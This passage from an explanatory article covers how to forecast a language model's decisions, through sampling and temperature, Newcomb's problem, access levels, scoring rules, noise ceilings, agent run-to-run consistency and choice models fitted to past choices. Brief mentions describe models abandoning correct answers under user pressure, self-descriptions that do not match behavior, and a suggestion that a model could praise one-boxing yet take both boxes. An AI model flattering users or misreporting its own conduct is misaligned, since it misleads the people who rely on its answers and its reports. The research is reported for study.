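# Predicting a language model's decisions without running it in full

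## What a predictor of a language model has to work with

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies use these programs to answer customers, edit code, query databases and issue refunds. In such work the model's output often amounts to a choice, such as whether to accept or refuse a request, which of two options to pick, or whether to call a software tool. That choice is the model's decision. People who deal with the model may want to know its decision in advance, or what it would decide in a case it has never been given. The target model is the model whose decision is being predicted. The predictor is whoever or whatever makes the prediction, which can be a person, a formula, another model, or the target model itself when it answers a question about its own behavior.

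Interest in predicting a language model's decisions comes partly from engineering, because firms want to know how an automated system will behave before they let it act. It also comes from philosophy, where Newcomb's problem has been discussed since 1969. In this thought experiment, an agent makes a choice that someone else has already predicted.

### From a prompt to a decision

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call these scores logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

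pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a number that controls how much randomness enters the choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, work through a toy case. A customer-support system has received a refund request, and four candidate tokens stand for four things it could do next. (A real model would need several tokens to spell out each action.)

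| Next action | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Looking up the order has the top score at every temperature. With greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, the model therefore looks up the order every time. Programmers also call this temperature zero, although the software has to treat it as a special case because the formula divides by T.

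With sampling, the system can also choose actions other than the most probable one. The software divides the range from 0 to 1 into four segments, each as long as one token's probability, then draws a number in that range and picks the token whose segment contains it. At T = 1, the segment for escalating the case runs from 0.637 to 0.839, so the system escalates if the draw is 0.70. The draw comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone who has the seed, the probabilities and the sampling code can work out the choice exactly.

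The chosen token becomes part of the text, and the model then computes new scores for the next token. Each token needs its own step, and the steps must happen in order, so long answers usually take longer than short ones. Changing one early token changes the input to every later step.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through the problem, before they answer. According to Hydari and Iqbal, the trace in the standard kind of model is a longer run of ordinary tokens, and the usual randomness comes from sampling those tokens, not from the network exploring many lines of thought at random and settling on one. (A company may add software around the model that searches over several traces or takes a vote among them.) The trace still makes the decision harder to predict, because the decision comes after hundreds or thousands of sampled tokens, any of which might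 change it.

An agent, as software companies use the word, is a model inside a loop. The surrounding program reads the model's output as an action, such as a call to a tool that looks up an order. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. The next decision therefore depends on things outside the model, such as what the database contained, what was on a web page that day, or whether a service timed out.

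The predictor has to work out what the model's text will do, but it can ignore most of the wording. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of twenty tokens, but the support system in the example can take only four actions, and many different wordings lead to each. Similar wordings can also lead to different decisions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries, one for customers whose status is "active" and the other for customers whose status is "active" or "pending". The queries differ by only a few tokens but can return different customers.

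### Forecast, full simulation and replay

A forecast is any statement of what the target model will decide, regardless of how the predictor produced it. One way to produce a forecast is a full simulation, which runs the target model on the complete input until it reaches its decision. A replay is a full simulation that aims to reproduce one particular run, including each random draw.

The difference between the last two matters whenever the model samples. Take the support system at T = 1. A predictor who runs it again with a new seed gets an independent draw from the same four probabilities, which matches the original only 47% of the time (the squares of the four probabilities add up to 0.467). A predictor who never runs the system and always answers "look up the order" is right 64% of the time. Running the system a hundred times and choosing the most common result also gives 64%, and more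 runs cannot raise that. To do better, the predictor must replay the original run with the same seed and get the same scores from the model, which commercial services sometimes fail to reproduce even under greedy decoding.

### Newcomb's problem and the accuracy it needs

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone.

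| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents the puzzle as a conflict between two principles that normally agree. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because together they hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, whatever the forecast was. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent performs them. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because agents who do so have mostly been forecast correctly and so mostly find the million.

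The two theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Suppose the forecast is right with probability R, whichever choice the agent makes. The expected payoff, given the choice, is R × $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 for two. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) calculates these payoffs for R = 0.9 and gets $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. The payoffs are equal at R = 0.5005, and one box has the higher expected payoff at any R above that.

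That low threshold depends on the payoffs. David Lewis (1979) gives the general rule in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*: if r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one, the theories recommend different choices once the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. If the large prize is ten times the small one, the predictor needs to be right 55% of the time. If the large prize is only $1,001 and the small one $1,000, the predictor needs 99.95%. A 2026 forum post, *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, reports that all the leading models took one box in Newcomb's problem. But a DeepSeek model switched to two boxes when the opaque box could hold at most $1,001. Its worked example assumed a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which is below the required 99.95%. Someone who knew only that the model took one box in the standard problem would have mispredicted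 its choice in this variant.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem need not be perfect. Nozick asked for a prediction that is "almost certainly" correct, and he presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do at 60%, and points out that much of the later literature uses a figure of about 90%.

A predictor can forecast a decision without simulating the agent. Lewis called simulation the predictive process "par excellence", but added that even a poor replica may have some predictive power, and that the most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same position. Neal describes a predictor that sorts people into categories, say by education and blood pressure, records how often each category has taken one box, and forecasts from the records. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*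 (2024) models a 75% accurate predictor as one that flips a coin to decide whether to simulate the agent. The 75% figure follows if the predictor guesses at random when it doesn't simulate.

Scott Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) presents an opposing view about the highest accuracies. It describes forecasting a person's choice as "you-complete", meaning that doing it reliably would take a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the person. Neal agrees for accuracies like 99.99%, and thinks that records and categories can only give lower accuracy. The need for such a simulation puts near-perfect prediction of human beings out of reach, since nobody can measure a brain in that detail, let alone run the simulation.

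This obstacle largely disappears with a language model, because its weights, the numbers fixed in training, are a file that can be copied any number of times. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), which studies games between agents able to simulate one another, suggests treating such a model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings. The predictor can run several copies, wipe their memory between runs and watch what they do in a staged situation. Neal argues that if the participant in Newcomb's problem is a program in an artificial environment, running a duplicate on a faster computer gives a perfect prediction before the original has begun to deliberate. Someone could actually set up this version, though Neal adds that it is a different problem from the one philosophers have argued about, which concerns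 humans.

### Levels of access

Neal's duplicate requires the weights, the prompt and control of the surroundings. Most people who deal with a language model have much less. Their access falls roughly into five levels, and each allows different methods.

| What the predictor has | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Published documentation | Estimates from benchmark results and published answers; a trial of the case on a different model |
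| A log of past choices | Fitting a formula to the choices and checking it on choices held back |
| Paid queries | Asking the target model what it would do; sampling it on similar cases; full simulation, if the predictor knows the complete input |
| The weights | Sampling without the provider's limits; exact logits; reading the decision from the internal state |
| The weights, the full prompt and the seed | Replay of a particular run |

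Documentation can cover a model's approach to specific kinds of decisions. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes results from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Of these, 407 have correct answers, and the other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box. A predictor facing a model in such a problem could start from the model's published attitudes without querying it. If there are no published results, the predictor can use a proxy model, usually a cheaper one, and hope its answers resemble the target's.

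A log provides evidence about the target model in the situations where it is used. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to language models' choices and found that it was good at predicting choices outside the data it was fitted to.

A predictor that can query the model can create evidence instead of waiting for it. The interface sometimes returns token probabilities as well as text, and a single query then shows how close the decision was, which would take many samples to estimate from text alone. A predictor that has the weights also has access to the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the decision from them.

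Auditors use a coarser scheme of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they disagree about what grey-box means. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the records of tool calls, with no view of the internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts logs and documentation in a separate category, outside the access levels. This last approach is the most sensible for prediction, because having one kind of access does not imply having the other. A company that rents a model to build a support agent has the full prompt and every past decision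 but no access to the weights, while a hobbyist who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but may not know what prompt a business uses with it.

An outsider trying to predict a closed model has the least to work with, and this situation is common. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful models run on their providers' own computers and can only be queried. An outsider can pay to query the model, but without the system prompt and the earlier conversation, those queries test a slightly different situation from the one being predicted. Charnock and colleagues add that rate limits can prevent an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically significant result.

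### The price of running the model

A full simulation runs the target model on the same input and for roughly the same number of tokens as the run it is meant to predict, so it takes about as much compute. Techniques that speed up generation, such as storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, speed up both the original run and the simulation. For a single important decision by a model that the predictor can run, this amount of compute is often acceptable, and there may be little reason to look for a more efficient method.

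Predicting a model's decision without a full run is useful when full runs are impossible or impractical. Often the predictor cannot run the target model on the true input at all. Sometimes one run is feasible but there are too many cases. A firm that wants to know how its support agent would treat 10,000 different complaints, with twenty samples of each, needs 200,000 runs. Some runs are also long. If the model decides after a reasoning trace of many thousands of tokens, the simulation has to generate its own trace before it reaches the decision. Simulating an agent also requires supplying the result of every tool call from a recording or a stand-in, because live calls could have real effects, such as issuing refunds.

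## Choosing what to predict and scoring the forecast

Anyone forecasting a model's decisions first has to choose what to predict. For the refund agent, the target could be what it will do with one complaint, the probability of each of its four actions, how often it escalates different kinds of complaint, or the exact words of its reply. A method that does well on one of these targets can do badly on another, and each target needs its own score.

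| Target | Usual score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| One decision on one prompt | Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are right | Whether the predictor knew which cases were uncertain |
| The probability of each option | Log loss or Brier score | Which prompts the errors came from |
| The rate of a behavior across situations | Correlation between forecast and measured rates | Whether the forecast rates are too high or too low overall |
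| The exact text | Exact match | Whether a different wording carries the same decision |

### Decisions and probabilities

Accuracy counts a forecast as right or wrong. Log loss scores a forecast that gives every option a probability. If the forecast gave probability q to the option the model chose, the loss is −ln q. Lower is better, and a forecast that gave that option 100% has a loss of 0.

The support system at temperature 1 shows the difference. It looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates 20%, asks for clarification 14% and denies the request 2%. Suppose one predictor assigns these probabilities and another assigns 97% to looking up the order and 1% to each of the other actions. Both rank looking up the order as most likely, so both have an accuracy of 64%. But the average log loss is 0.96 for the first predictor and 1.68 for the second, which is overconfident. Giving all four actions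 equal probability would have scored better than the second predictor, with a log loss of 1.39.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Like log loss, it is a proper scoring rule, so predictors get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the Brier score to judge how well agents forecast their own success. They also measure calibration and discrimination separately. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and they discriminate well if the events that happen got higher probabilities than the ones that don't. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA, a set of tasks for general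 assistants, discrimination has not, and in some of the newest models it has worsened.

### Rates across situations

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested fifteen ways of forecasting how often twelve models show a behavior in different situations. In their test of sycophancy, each situation is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Their main score is the Pearson correlation between the forecast and measured rates. It measures how well a predictor identifies where a behavior is more common, so a constant guess scores zero even if it is close to the average.

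However, correlation doesn't measure whether the overall level of a forecast is right. A forecast that is 30 percentage points too low in every situation still has a perfect correlation, so Blandfort and Pawar also report the average size of the error and its direction. The best score depends on how the forecast will be used. An auditor deciding which complaints to examine first needs them ranked correctly, while a firm budgeting for refunds needs an accurate estimate of how often the model will grant them.

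An overall rate can also stay steady while the individual decisions change. *MemCode* (2026), which introduces a memory system for agents, reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature zero. The best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. Two of the runs had 1,200 and 1,199 correct answers. Between them, accuracy on questions about time fell from 77.88% to 76.95% while accuracy on two other kinds of question rose, so more than one answer must have changed. A forecast of 78% would closely match the overall rate but wouldn't identify which questions the system will get wrong.

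### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given the randomness in the behavior and in its measurement. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, for example, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) score models on how closely their ratings of arguments match those of human experts. A perfect match would score 100, but Cooper and colleagues expect the best possible model to score about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy.

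For decisions, suppose a model either accepts or refuses each request. On half the prompts it picks its usual option 90% of the time, and on the other half 60%. A predictor who knows the usual option for every prompt is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75% of the time. Naming the less usual option would be right only 10% or 40% of the time, so no predictor who is blind to the random draws can average above 75%. (On a short test, one might do so by luck.)

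A forecaster who reaches this ceiling can still learn more about the model. Stating 90% on the steady prompts and 60% on the unsteady ones gives the same accuracy as stating 75% on all of them, and both forecasts are calibrated. Only log loss distinguishes them, at 0.50 for the first and 0.56 for the second.

The rate at which two runs of the model agree underestimates the ceiling, because the second run adds random variation of its own and a forecast of the usual option does not. In the example, the two runs agree only 67% of the time. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a case of this with human respondents. The study split the respondents randomly into halves and, within each half, ranked the questions by how much answers differed with ideology. The two rankings correlated at 0.35, but a language model's forecast correlated at 0.47 with the ranking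 from a half.

For rates, researchers often split the data this way and then correct for the smaller samples. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) calculates the reliability of the full data as R = 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between the two halves, and takes the square root of R as the ceiling. If the halves correlate at 0.6, R is 0.75 and no forecast can be expected to correlate with the measured rates above 0.87. Duan wanted to forecast which mathematics problems a model would get better at with further training. For one model, the best signal available beforehand correlated with the gains at 0.52. The ceiling was 0.95, so the signal accounted for about 30% of the explainable variance (0.52²/0.95²). If the ceiling had been 0.55, the same correlation would have been almost as high as possible.

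Estimates of the noise ceiling can be wrong. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, examined four common estimators from neuroscience, where estimating the ceiling is standard, and found that existing methods underestimate it in various settings. A forecast that seems to beat the ceiling may therefore do so only because the estimate was too low.

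### Why a replay can exceed the ceiling

A predictor's ceiling depends on the information it has. *Vision Is Not Overhead* (2026) proves a version of this for a predictor that forecasts a quantity a from a single signal H. The predictor can explain at most Var(E[a | H]) / Var(a) of the variance in a, which is the variance of the average value of a given H divided by the total variance of a. A more informative signal raises this ceiling.

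The seed is extra information of this kind. A predictor with the seed and the model's exact scores can also determine when the model will make its unusual choice, so a replay can be right every time on prompts where other predictors can't exceed 75% accuracy.

*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, a 2026 study of how well compressed models use tools in Polish, shows that the same gap can exist without sampling. Three models received 180 pairs of identical prompts at temperature zero, at different points in a run. The raw outputs matched in only 100 pairs, probably because of rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. But when the researchers reran one whole set of 80 tasks, every trajectory (the sequence of steps the agent took) was identical to the original. A predictor who knew only the prompt therefore could not have reached 100% accuracy, even though the rerun did.

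### Baselines and Newcomb's problem

A baseline is the score that a predictor can get without using any information specific to the target model. The simplest such predictor always makes the same guess. Another predicts the average of other models' behavior, as Blandfort and Pawar do.

The gap between the baseline and the ceiling is the most that a skilled forecast can gain. If the model in the 90% and 60% example usually accepts on every prompt, always guessing "accept" already scores 75%, and no forecast can improve on it. If the model usually accepts on half of each group of prompts and usually refuses on the rest, always guessing "accept" scores 50%, and a forecast with 70% accuracy gains four fifths of the possible improvement.

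On Newcomb's problem, a forecaster can barely improve on the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. For *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a June 2025 post, the blogger jacktlab asked nine models whether they would take one box or two. All nine chose one box, although a Mistral model first declined to answer and had to be told to choose. The 2026 forum post discussed earlier found the same agreement among newer models. Someone who predicts "one box" for every model will therefore be right nearly every time without showing any insight into them. Among philosophers in the 2020 survey that jacktlab cites, 39% favored two boxes and 31% one, so the same guess for everyone would be right less than half the time.

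A better test uses questions on which models differ. In the forum post's $1,001 variant, the Kimi and DeepSeek models switched to two boxes, and the others that answered did not. Forecasting which models would switch takes some knowledge of individual models.

Questions with correct answers have a different weakness, because a predictor can forecast a strong model's answers by solving the questions. Cooper and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the 407 such questions in DTBench right. A predictor who is good at decision theory could therefore forecast the correct answer each time and be right 98% of the time without having seen any of the model's earlier answers. The 40% that Epoch AI reports for random guessing is thus too low a baseline for a predictor. The 130 attitude questions are a better test of a predictor because they have no correct answer from which to infer the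 model's choice.

### What a model says and what it does

The surveys of Newcomb's problem record what models say they would do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between a model's stated preferences, which are the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences, which are the choices it makes in concrete situations. jacktlab points out that a model facing an unreliable predictor would gain by praising one-boxing and then taking both boxes. It is also unclear what would count as acting, rather than talking, for a program that only produces text. jacktlab suggests that models might choose differently when working as agents or if they believed the stakes were real.

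The gap is easy to measure in more ordinary cases. Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user. Its answer was 0% for every subject, but its measured rate varied by subject. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that the models' descriptions of themselves were almost identical from run to run, with correlations of at least 0.965, but did not match their behavior well. Someone who forecasts these descriptions could get an excellent score and still be wrong about what the models do.

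### How far agents repeat themselves

For agents, the highest accuracy a forecast can reach depends heavily on which part of the behavior it predicts. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models.

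Yagubyan compared every pair of runs of a task. To score the choice and order of tools, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. This score averaged 0.87. The score for arguments, the details the model fills in when it calls a tool, was the share of details that the two runs had in common, and it averaged 0.69. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. On deliberately vague tasks, such as "What should I focus on this week?", the scores fell to 0.79 for tools and 0.52 for arguments.

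The 0.87 measures similarity between runs and is not an upper limit on a forecast's accuracy. Two runs of eight calls that differ in a single call score 0.875, but a predictor who must name the whole sequence would get one of them wrong. The tasks were also short, averaging about three calls even for the hard ones, which leaves little room for the order to vary. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on longer work, mostly at temperature zero, and found that the agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order. Differences in arguments matter when the argument is the decision being predicted, such as the size of a refund. Other differences may not matter. In Yagubyan's data, differences in arguments had no significant relation to whether the task succeeded, since many were only different spellings or date formats.

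Models differ a lot in how many routes they take. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models use tools to search for and retrieve documents while answering 200 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7. The temperature-zero figures come from a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each.

| Model | Distinct action sequences in ten runs | In five runs at temperature zero |
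|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 2.3 |

Yagubyan found a similar range, from 1.6 sequences per task for three OpenAI models to 3.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. These are all older models, so the figures are better evidence that models differ than of how consistent current models are.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to leave the expected path. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that if an agent makes four independent decisions and each goes a certain way 60% of the time, all four go that way only 13% of the time. Even if each step independently follows its most likely course 95% of the time, an agent completes twenty steps without deviating in 36% of runs, and fifty steps in 8%. Real agents' steps are not independent, and an agent can recover from a detour. Still, Mehta found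 that questions that took more steps also produced more distinct sequences, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74 depending on the model. Even the best possible step-by-step forecast of a long task is therefore likely to have low accuracy.

The result of a long task can be much easier to forecast than the steps that lead to it. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 739 questions about a software company's products. The agent found the right page in all ten runs for 50.9% of the questions and in at least one run for 69.4%. On average, it found the page for 61.5% of the questions in each run. So for 81.5% of the questions, it either always found the page or never did. Someone who knew the results for those questions and guessed "found" for the rest would have predicted about 92% of all runs correctly. The answers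 varied much more in wording than in meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of answers scored 0.90 for similarity of meaning and 0.49 for wording.

In Yagubyan's study, 60% of the first differences between runs also appeared in the first two steps. A predictor who watches the agent's first steps before forecasting the rest can therefore reach a higher accuracy than one who must forecast before the run starts.

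### Checks that expose a bad forecast

A forecasting method can look good because its maker adjusted it to the cases used to score it. Holding some situations back for scoring prevents this. Blandfort and Pawar chose each method's settings on one set of situations, then scored it once on a set they had not used. When they tested methods within the first set, they held out whole groups of related situations. Otherwise, a predictor could succeed on a "new" case by memorizing a near copy of it.

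Swapping the order of the options catches a different mistake. Suppose the cooperative option always comes first in the test prompts and the model tends to pick whatever comes first. A predictor who believes the model is cooperative will score well until someone lists the options in the other order. Blandfort and Pawar swapped the order in their comparisons for this reason. Rewording the prompt is a similar check. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed widely in how much paraphrasing affected their performance.

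One sample per prompt is too few to distinguish a decision that the model makes 60% of the time from one that it makes 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues plan to require 60 trials without a miss before accepting that an agent does something more than 95% of the time, because an agent at exactly 95% would pass that test less than 5% of the time. Measuring the average noise over many prompts takes fewer samples per prompt. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes sampling 200 prompts a second time with a different seed and using the typical difference between the two answers as the noise level. Forecast errors no larger than this noise would produce are not evidence against the forecast.

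## Forecasting from a model's past choices

A predictor with a record of the target model's choices can fit a formula to that record and use it to forecast the next choice. Economists have long studied people's choices between products, jobs and gambles this way. With the formula, a forecast takes a little arithmetic and no further access to the model. Its accuracy depends on how closely the new case resembles the ones in the record.

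### Fitting a choice model

The record can come from a log of ordinary use, but an experiment is better because the predictor decides what varies. Suppose a firm wants to know how its support agent chooses between two ways of settling a complaint. The predictor lists the attributes that might matter, such as the size of the refund and the speed of the settlement, and writes pairs of options in which each option is better on at least one attribute. If one option were better on all of them, the choice would reveal little about the model's priorities. The model then chooses from each pair several times, with each option listed first half the time.

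The predictor next turns the attributes into numbers (for example, −1 for low, 0 for medium and 1 for high), fits a formula to most of the choices, and tests it on the rest. All versions of a pair must go in the same set, whether for fitting or for testing.

For a choice between two options, the usual formula is logistic regression. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the differences between option A and option B on each attribute, positive where A is better. The probability that the model chooses A is then

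P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …))).

Each weight β measures how much an attribute affects the choice. The intercept β₀ captures any tendency to pick whichever option is labeled A. Fitting the formula means finding the β values that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimizing log loss.

Suppose the intercept is 0.1 and the weights are 1.2 and 0.8. Option A is one step better on the first attribute and two steps worse on the second. The sum is 0.1 + 1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.3, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^0.3), or 43%. The predictor should forecast B with 57% confidence. If the two options swap labels, the sum becomes 0.1 − 1.2 + 1.6 = 0.5, and the model picks the option now called A 62% of the time. The same option is therefore chosen 43% of the time when labeled A and 38% when labeled B, entirely because of the intercept.

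Variants of the formula suit other kinds of choice. If price is one of the attributes, the weights imply how much the model would pay for the others. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) infers this amount from models' choices. If the outcomes are uncertain, the choice also depends on what the model treats as likely. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues therefore ask the model for its probabilities as well as its choice, then look for the penalties on outcomes that best explain both.

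### Accuracy on simple trade-offs

Freedman and Toni, in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, applied this procedure to four model families, each with and without reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two software options, each with four attributes graded low, medium or high. For the drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the prompt asked for the option that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years. Freedman and Toni wrote 400 pairs for fitting and 100 for testing. Each pair had four versions, with the order of the attributes and the option called A varied between them. The model answered each version three times, giving 4,800 choices for fitting each formula and 1,200 for testing it.

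The formulas predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test pairs. For comparison, a simple rule that picks the option that is better on more attributes predicted 63.4%, and one that adds up the sizes of the advantages, counting every attribute equally, predicted 69.2%. Fitting weights to the individual model therefore gained about 11 percentage points over the better rule.

The prompt also told the model to name the attribute that mattered most. In the formula, this is the attribute whose weight times its difference contributes most to the predicted choice. The model named that attribute 61.0% of the time. The table shows results averaged over the three topics.

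| Model | Choices predicted, no reasoning | Choices predicted, reasoning | Named attribute matches, no reasoning | Named attribute matches, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

Reasoning made every model's choices somewhat harder to predict on average, though accuracy fell by only about two percentage points for three of the four, and it rose on some topics. Ministral's 12-point drop is harder to interpret because its reasoning version is a separately trained model, not the same model with a setting changed. In the other three models, reasoning also brought the named attribute closer to the one the formula identified.

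More elaborate formulas hardly helped. One that weighted small and large differences separately and another that used the model's past choices for each exact combination of differences both predicted between 80% and 81% of choices. Much of the remaining error is probably due to randomness in the model's answers. When Freedman and Toni compared a model's twelve answers to the same pair (four versions, three samples each), two answers agreed only 73% of the time. If a model picks its usual option with probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 73% when p is about 84%. A predictor who knows only the pair therefore has a noise ceiling of about 84%, or lower if p varies from pair to pair.

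When the attribute a model names differs from the formula's, the formula's is usually the better guide to the choice. Some of these disagreements are close calls. The two attributes differed in 42% of cases in the quarter where the formula's top two contributions were closest, and in 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. But in 314 cases of disagreement, Freedman and Toni also tested the effect of removing one attribute from the prompt. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36%. A model's stated reasons therefore help predict its choices, but less than its past choices do.

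The method also worked with more attributes. For hospital cybersecurity plans with six attributes, new formulas predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's when neither model used reasoning. These formulas were fitted to their own 400 pairs, so the result doesn't show that weights from one topic can predict choices in another.

### Utilities for whole outcomes

Some options are hard to break into attributes. A predictor can instead give each outcome a single number, its utility, and estimate these numbers from choices between pairs of outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this for seven models using a Thurstonian model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of outcome i as varying at random around an average μᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ. The probability of choosing i over j is

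P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the square root equals 1, the model should choose i 84% of the time.

The outcomes fell into four domains: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different countries, saving the lives of animals of different species, and political proposals. Each domain had between 136 and 168 outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman held back 5% of the possible pairs and fitted the utilities to answers on the others, with a median of about 9,100 questions for each model and domain. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, with a range of 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and domain.

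This accuracy is higher than Freedman and Toni's, but the test was easier in some ways. The models answered at temperature zero, which removes most randomness. Many of the questions about saving lives also involved different numbers of lives, and the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved within a group. A rule that favored larger numbers might have predicted many of these choices. For the political proposals, which have no such numbers, accuracy averaged 92.1%.

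Predicting choices in held-out pairs is also a weaker test than predicting choices that involve new outcomes. The held-out pairs drew their outcomes from the same lists as the pairs used for fitting, so the predictor already had a utility for each outcome. It has no utility for an outcome outside those lists until the model has compared that outcome with others. But a formula based on attributes can score a new option, provided the option differs from the old ones only in attributes that the formula includes.

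Money is a convenient middle case because a formula can assign a utility to any amount. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure sum and a gamble with two equally likely results. Versions of prospect theory, which values gains and losses along curves and lets losses count for more, fitted best for eight of the models and predicted between 73% and 95% of choices. No formula fitted Llama 4 Maverick well. For five of the models, a predictor could do nearly as well by comparing the gamble's average payoff with the sure sum. These models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower.

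### From one kind of decision to another

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the fitted utilities would predict something other than a choice. They asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate passages from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three other models then compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

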